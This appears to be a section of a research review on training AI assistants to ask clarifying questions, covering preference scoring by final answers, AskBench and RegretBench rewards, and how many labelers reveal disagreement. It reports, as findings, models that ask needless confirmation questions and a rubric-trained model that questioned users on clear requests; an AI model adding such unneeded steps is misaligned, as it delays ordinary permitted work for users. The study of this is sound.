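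Telling a model to ask whenever it is uncertain wouldn't be enough. In the puzzle, adding similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) similarly reports that models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were worse at detecting that a name fits several people or that a criterion is missing than at detecting a false claim in a request. This is probably because only the false claim conflicts with what they find.

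Models can also ask too many questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes models that work out what the user means and then ask for confirmation anyway, or that ask whether to show a sum, an average or a count when the request already implies the answer. Training therefore has to teach an assistant which requests need a question and which question to ask.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

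Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual preference labels are part of the problem. Labelers normally compare only the assistant's next message. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess. The researchers therefore judge a question by what the assistant can do with the reply:

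1. Take a request for which people have recorded one or more answers. Each distinct answer stands for one user, who expects that answer.
2. Have the assistant write one direct answer and six possible clarifying questions.
3. For each clarifying question, have another model play each user and reply. This model knows which answer the user expects.
4. Have the assistant answer each user in light of the reply.
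5. Score each direct answer or question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expect.
6. Prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
7. Train the assistant on these preferences with DPO.

With k users, the score is

score = (1/k) Σ matchᵢ

where matchᵢ is 1 if user i gets the expected answer and 0 otherwise.

One AmbigQA question asks for the most points scored in an NBA game. The recorded answers are 100, the record for one player, and 370, the record for both teams combined. Here is how three possible responses might score:

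| Assistant's first response | User who expects 100 gets | User who expects 370 gets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100" | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| "In the regular season or the playoffs?" | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| "By one player or by both teams?" | 100 | 370 | 1 |

The question about players and teams beats the direct answer because it helps both users. The question about the season doesn't help either of them, so it ties with the direct answer and loses under the tie rule.

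Like majority labels, this training data has one winner per pair. But the winner reflects the disagreement, because a response scores highest only if it works for people who expected different answers. If labelers had voted on the first message alone, those thinking of the individual record would probably have chosen "100", and the others would have had no good answer to choose.

The method does drop the size of each group. Since each distinct answer counts as one user, a reading that 95 of 100 people share has the same weight as one that 5 share. A developer with separate labels could restore the shares by changing the score to

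score = Σ pᵢ × matchᵢ − c

where pᵢ is the share of labelers who gave answer i, and c is the burden of a question (zero for a direct answer). If c is 0.1 and people split 50–50, the good question scores 0.9 and the direct answer 0.5. If they split 95–5, the direct answer wins by 0.95 to 0.9. The original score would prefer the question in both cases. This correction could matter a lot, given Zhang and Choi's earlier finding that clarification helped GPT-3 much less when they sampled readings from labelers' answers than when every reading counted equally.

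Disagreement was also rare in the preference training data. The researchers drew that data from NQ-Open, the larger collection of Google searches that AmbigQA builds on. Up to five people answered each NQ-Open question, but only about 10% of the training questions have more than one distinct answer. Some of those answers differ only in form, such as a car's weight in kilograms and in pounds. AmbigQA supplied the 1,960 questions in the final test and examples for an earlier stage of training.

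### How much did the new labels help?

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models and measured how well the models' answers matched those the simulated users expected. They used an F1 score from 0 to 100, which falls when a model gives wrong answers or omits expected ones. An answer that follows a clarifying question counts only if it goes to the right user.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
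|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus preferences from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, plus preferences based on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with preferences based on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

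Preferences based on the final answers beat those from the ordinary reward model by 4 to 6 points (the researchers report about 5%). Only part of this gain comes from resolving ambiguity. The advantage on ambiguous questions was 2.5 points for Llama 2, 5.0 for Llama 3 and 2.9 for Gemma. On clear questions, where there should be nothing to clarify, it was about 7 points for all three models.

The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even to a clear question. Another possible explanation is that the simulated users gave hints. They knew the expected answer, and a reply can narrow the possibilities without naming it, so discarding the replies that contained the answer, as the researchers did, would not remove every hint. For example, a simulated user asking who wrote a novel could reply that it was a British woman born in the 1880s, but someone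 who needed to ask couldn't. Training on questions with only one recorded answer may also have encouraged the models to ask questions that draw out such hints.

The evidence on deciding when to ask is weaker. The researchers report a 3% improvement over existing methods, but the result depends on the measure. With Llama 2, the model that could choose whether to ask answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched AmbigQA's labels of questions as clear or ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate and 59.0% for a separate classifier. Always asking would have matched about 60% of the labels, the share of test questions that are ambiguous.

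The model did better than the classifier, 61.9% to 57.7%, on a measure that counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question is clear and the model's answer is correct. This makes sense because the training rewards asking a clarifying question when the model can use the reply, not when people consider the request ambiguous. A developer has to decide which of these goals matters more.

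### Do the different answers have to come from people?

Zhang, Knox and Choi also tested whether a model could supply the alternative answers. For the examples that taught the assistant how to ask, they used either AmbigQA's human answers or guesses that they sampled repeatedly from Llama 2. After the same preference training, the scores were:

| Source of the answers behind the example questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
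|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.9 | 34.9 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 | 28.3 | 36.4 | 32.9 |
| Both | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The model's guesses worked slightly better than the human answers, especially for Llama 2 itself. The researchers had expected that the requests that are ambiguous to a model often differ from those that are ambiguous to people. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) also treats ambiguity as depending partly on the model. If so, a developer needs to know where a particular assistant goes wrong as well as where people disagree.

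This doesn't show that human answers are unnecessary. The researchers kept a set of guesses only if at least one matched a human answer, and the later preference training used human answers in every case. The combined set was also twice as large as either of the others, which may explain its lead.

Some of the model's alternatives were readings that people are unlikely to have. For a question about whether the Red Army or the White Army won, Llama 2 had given both armies as answers. GPT-4 then wrote a clarifying question asking whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle, which treated what was probably a factual mistake as an ambiguity. Separate labels from people can show whether anyone reads the request that way.

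### Can simulated users replace real ones?

The researchers describe their method as a task for human labelers, who would reply to each clarifying question, see the assistant's final answer and then say which response they preferred. In the experiments, however, the researchers had models play all of the labelers to save money.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had simulated users and people judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. The two groups agreed on 72 of 89 conversations (81%), but labeling every conversation "satisfied" would have matched people slightly more often, on 74 of the 89. The simulated users also accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected, although 15 cases are too few for a precise error rate. A developer who trains on simulated satisfaction should therefore have people replay at least some of the conversations.

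### Rewards and benchmarks with one correct intention

Most newer work on teaching assistants to ask doesn't use disagreement between people. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduce AskBench, in which a language model removes details from complete exam questions and lists what it removed. For example, "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" lacks the patient's age and medical history, how suddenly the pain began, and what the ECG showed. A model judge uses the list as a rubric to check the assistant's questions. It also plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks for.

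The researchers also use such rubrics to train an assistant. The judge's verdicts become these rewards:

| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some items on the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about every item on the list | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
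| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training with the rubric taught a 7-billion-parameter model to ask for information it needed. The model answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly after training, up from 33.2% before. It had obtained every missing detail before giving 68% of its final answers, up from 21%.

The rubric training was less successful at teaching the model when not to ask. On a separate set of tasks, the share of clear requests that the model answered without asking fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages suggest that there were only eight clear tasks, so this may mean three unnecessary questions. But the result is unsurprising, because the training used requests with missing details and penalized every early answer, so the model had little chance to learn when a question is unnecessary.

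AskBench doesn't capture disagreement between people. Each incomplete request comes from one original question, and a model decides which details are missing. The rewards give these details equal weight, although two doctors might disagree about which ones they need for a diagnosis. The same model also acts as the judge, simulates the user and supplies the rewards, so any bias in its criteria for good questions affects all three.

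Other training methods also don't use human disagreement. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask about incomplete software tasks. Its reward gives equal weight to avoiding redundant questions, avoiding generic ones, asking what users can answer, and asking about the kinds of information that most affect whether the task succeeds. *CLAIM* relies on the model's own uncertainty. These signals make sense when the developer can check the result, for example by running tests on code, but they don't measure how many people would understand a request differently.

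Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduce RegretBench, which tests whether a model asks efficiently. Each request has several possible intentions, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model's score for a conversation is

reward = success − λ × tokens − penalties

where success is 1 if the model settles on the right intention and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price of each token that the assistant writes. A long question therefore costs more than a short one. The penalties cover such things as irrelevant questions and questions asked after the intention is already clear. "Regret" is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference strategy.

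| Model | Right intention | Average questioning turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the user's intention about equally often, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns. GPT-4.1 asked much more often here than on AmbigQA, where it almost never did. The comparison is rough because the requests and set-ups were different, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 is able to ask and usually doesn't by default.

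RegretBench includes several intentions per request but doesn't record how common each one is. The simulated user is equally likely to have any of them, and Ta and colleagues removed requests where one interpretation clearly dominates. These are often the requests where an assistant shouldn't ask. If 95% of people mean the same thing by a request, guessing that meaning is right 95% of the time, but a benchmark that drew two intentions equally often would score the guess as right only half the time. Vote shares from labelers could correct this and allow the benchmark to include such requests.

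### Putting the decision to ask to a vote

A more direct approach is to have several people judge whether an assistant should ask. In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for an Adobe assistant that helps business customers with their data. Three people labeled each of 100 real requests that an existing system had flagged as ambiguous. Each labeler either wrote a clarifying question or marked that none was needed. If the three disagreed about whether to ask, a fourth person labeled the request, and a fifth broke any remaining tie. The researchers kept the majority label.

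A request on which people split 3–2 therefore looks the same in the final data as one on which they agreed 3–0. The researchers report how similar the labelers' questions were in wording and meaning, but not how often the labelers disagreed about whether to ask. They wanted the assistant to ask only when necessary. ECLAIR was right about 90% of the time when it decided to ask, compared with 73% for the earlier system, but it found only 64% of the requests that needed a question, down from 83%. With the votes, the researchers could have checked whether people also disagreed about the requests it missed.

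He, Popa and Danilevsky do show where such disagreement occurs. Two of them independently judged 80 requests, including 20 that look ambiguous but are clear in context. They disagreed on only four, all among those 20. An example of this kind of request is "Which one has the best battery life?", which seems to be about an unidentified product but asks for a comparison of all the products under discussion. When the researchers left such examples out of the training data, their model became much less accurate on borderline requests.

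People also disagree about which question to ask. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), pairs of labelers picked the best clarifying question from a list and marked every valid one. Their chance-corrected agreement on the best question was 0.15, but it was 0.87 when one labeler's best question only had to be among the other's valid ones. Although the looser standard is much easier to meet, it fits the task better because different questions can get the user to the right answer. Labelers should therefore mark every acceptable question, as with the response sets discussed earlier.

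Labelers can vote against asking for different reasons. One might find the request clear, another might find it ambiguous but harmless, and a third might dislike being questioned. Testoni and Fernández found so much variation in when people ask that they doubt whether copying human behavior is the best way to teach a model. Votes on what the request means are likely to be more useful, because the developer can decide separately how much a wrong guess matters.

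Real users can supply some of this information. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) used a conversational assistant's logs and treated an ambiguous request as needing a question if the user was dissatisfied with the result. It also suggests learning from questions an assistant has already asked, by labeling a question unnecessary if the user picked the interpretation the assistant ranked first and useful if the user picked another.

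That rule can mislead when applied to one user at a time. If 70% of users choose the top interpretation, 70% of the questions count as unnecessary under the rule, but asking everyone may still be worthwhile because the assistant can't know in advance who is in the other 30%. It is better to use the log to count how often users choose each interpretation. Murzaku and colleagues offer users buttons for the possible meanings of a request, and clicks on such buttons would show what share of real users intended each one.

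### How many labelers does it take to notice a split?

A developer can't learn from a disagreement that never appears in the data. If a share p of the population chooses one label and everyone else chooses the other, the chance that both labels appear among n random labelers is

P(split appears) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 70–30 split, the chance that two labelers disagree is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. The last row of the table shows how often mistakes create an apparent split when everyone really agrees but each person has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong label.

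| True division | 2 labelers | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 10 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 70–30 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 90–10 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 100–0, with 5% mistakes | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a recent human preference dataset, has three to five labelers per item. That is enough to notice most 70–30 splits, but with three labelers, more than a third of them would look unanimous. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets have either one labeler per item or one merged label, so they show no splits.

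More labelers also create more false alarms. With ten, a single dissenting vote is weak evidence of a real division, because mistakes alone would produce at least one such vote on 40% of the items that everyone agrees about. The developer can instead require at least two votes on each side. Ten labelers would then detect 85% of the 70–30 splits, with false alarms on 9% of the items that everyone agrees about. Five labelers would detect only 44% of the splits, with false alarms on 2%.

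Collecting labels in stages is cheaper than collecting ten for every request. If 20% of requests divide people 70–30 and everyone agrees on the rest, except that 5% of labels are mistakes, a developer who starts with three labelers and adds seven whenever the three disagree needs an average of 4.7 labels per request. But part of the saving comes from missing 37% of the real splits, because the first three labelers happen to agree on them. ECLAIR's procedure has the same weakness. Checking a random sample of the apparently unanimous requests with more labelers would at least show how many splits the developer is missing.

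Noticing a split also takes fewer people than measuring it. If people are split 70–30, ten labelers will nearly always include someone from each side, but the percentages among those ten will typically be off by about 14 points. That may be accurate enough to decide that an assistant should ask when the stakes are high, but not when the decision depends on whether 10% or 20% of users mean something else.

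### What to record besides the vote

Even a perfectly measured split reveals little about why people disagree, as Chen and colleagues point out in their study of labelers' habits, so the developer also needs each labeler's reading of the request. For the coffee question, a useful record might be:

| Labeler | Choice | What the labeler thought the user wanted | Choice if the user is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
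| 1 | A | Quick general advice | A |
| 2 | B | Advice that is safe with high blood pressure | A |
| 3 | B | Quick general advice | B |

Labeler 2 would switch to A after learning that the user is healthy, so asking about the user's health would resolve the disagreement between labelers 1 and 2. Labeler 3 would still prefer B, perhaps because they like careful answers. Labelers 2 and 3 both voted for B, so the votes alone don't reveal this difference.

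The reasons for a label should come from the person who chose it, because someone else can usually think of a plausible reason, but it may not be the real one. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) contrasts e-SNLI, an inference dataset in which other people explained the labels later, with LiveNLI and VariErr, whose labelers explained their own choices. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) recommends collecting a detailed comment with each label to study why people interpret a text differently.

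However, asking labelers to state what the user wants could change their votes, because they may notice an ambiguity they would otherwise have missed. Asking after the vote avoids this, but labelers may then invent a justification for how they voted. A developer could test for both problems by asking some labelers before the vote and others after, then comparing the results.

Labels are easier to interpret when the dataset records who gave each one. If someone recommends a clarifying question for nearly every request, their recommendation is weak evidence that a particular request needs one. It is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who rarely recommends asking.

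### Which requests should more people see?

Having ten labelers give written reasons for every request would be expensive, so the developer has to choose which requests to spend the money on. In an early example, *Visual Question* (2016) trained a system to predict whether people would give different answers to a question about an image, and collected extra answers only where the system predicted disagreement. The paper estimated that this would save 19 forty-hour weeks of work and $1,800 over 121,512 questions, compared with the usual approach.

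Predicting disagreement over chatbot answers is much harder, as the weak correlations in earlier sections showed. A developer might instead have people label the requests on which a model judge is most uncertain, but Lail (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that this confuses two kinds of uncertainty. The judge may not predict reliably how people will vote, which more labels can fix. Or it may predict with fair confidence that people are evenly split, and then more labels will mostly confirm the split.

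Lail's method treats the judge's predicted vote as a certain number of human labels and adds the real labels to it. Suppose the judge predicts a 50–50 split on two requests, and its prediction is worth five labels. One request has no human labels yet, and the other has ten, split 5–5. The best estimate for both is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, so a rule based on entropy would rank them equally. But the typical error of the estimate is about 20 percentage points for the first request and 12 for the second. Five more labels, split 3–2, would reduce these errors to about 15 and 11 points, so new labels are more useful on the request that has none.

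Lail tested this on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, using GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge and revealing up to ten human labels per item. Each rule then chose 10% of the items for further labeling:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Where the estimate of the vote is least certain | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |

The new method removed 83% more error than choosing items by entropy, but choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as the new method. The judge's confidence was no help. It averaged above 90 out of 100, although the judge's predicted distributions were about three times as far from the human votes as the votes of two groups of 50 people were from each other.

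These results are about estimating how people vote. To teach an assistant when to ask, the developer also needs to know people's reasons on requests where the split between labelers is well established. It therefore makes sense to collect more votes on requests with few labels, and to pay for written interpretations and reasons on requests where the votes already show a clear split.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

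As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used labelers' disagreement over preferences directly to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues used the disagreement to improve reward models and examine model judges. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained assistants to ask clarifying questions, but they used differing factual answers rather than split votes on an assistant's responses. Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi worked on both studies, and combining the two methods would be a natural next step.

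Such an experiment could start with requests on which ten people have voted and recorded their readings. Where different readings explain the split, each labeler would answer the assistant's clarifying question and judge the final response. The researchers could then train three copies of an assistant:

- one on preferences that take account of how many labelers had each reading
- one on the majority label for the assistant's first response
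- one that asks as often as the first copy, but on randomly chosen requests

The people who wrote the test requests would judge the results, since they know what they meant. The copy that asks at random is a control, because users may like an assistant that asks more questions even if it asks them at the wrong times. If the copy trained on readings did no better than the random one, the extra labels would not have taught it when to ask.
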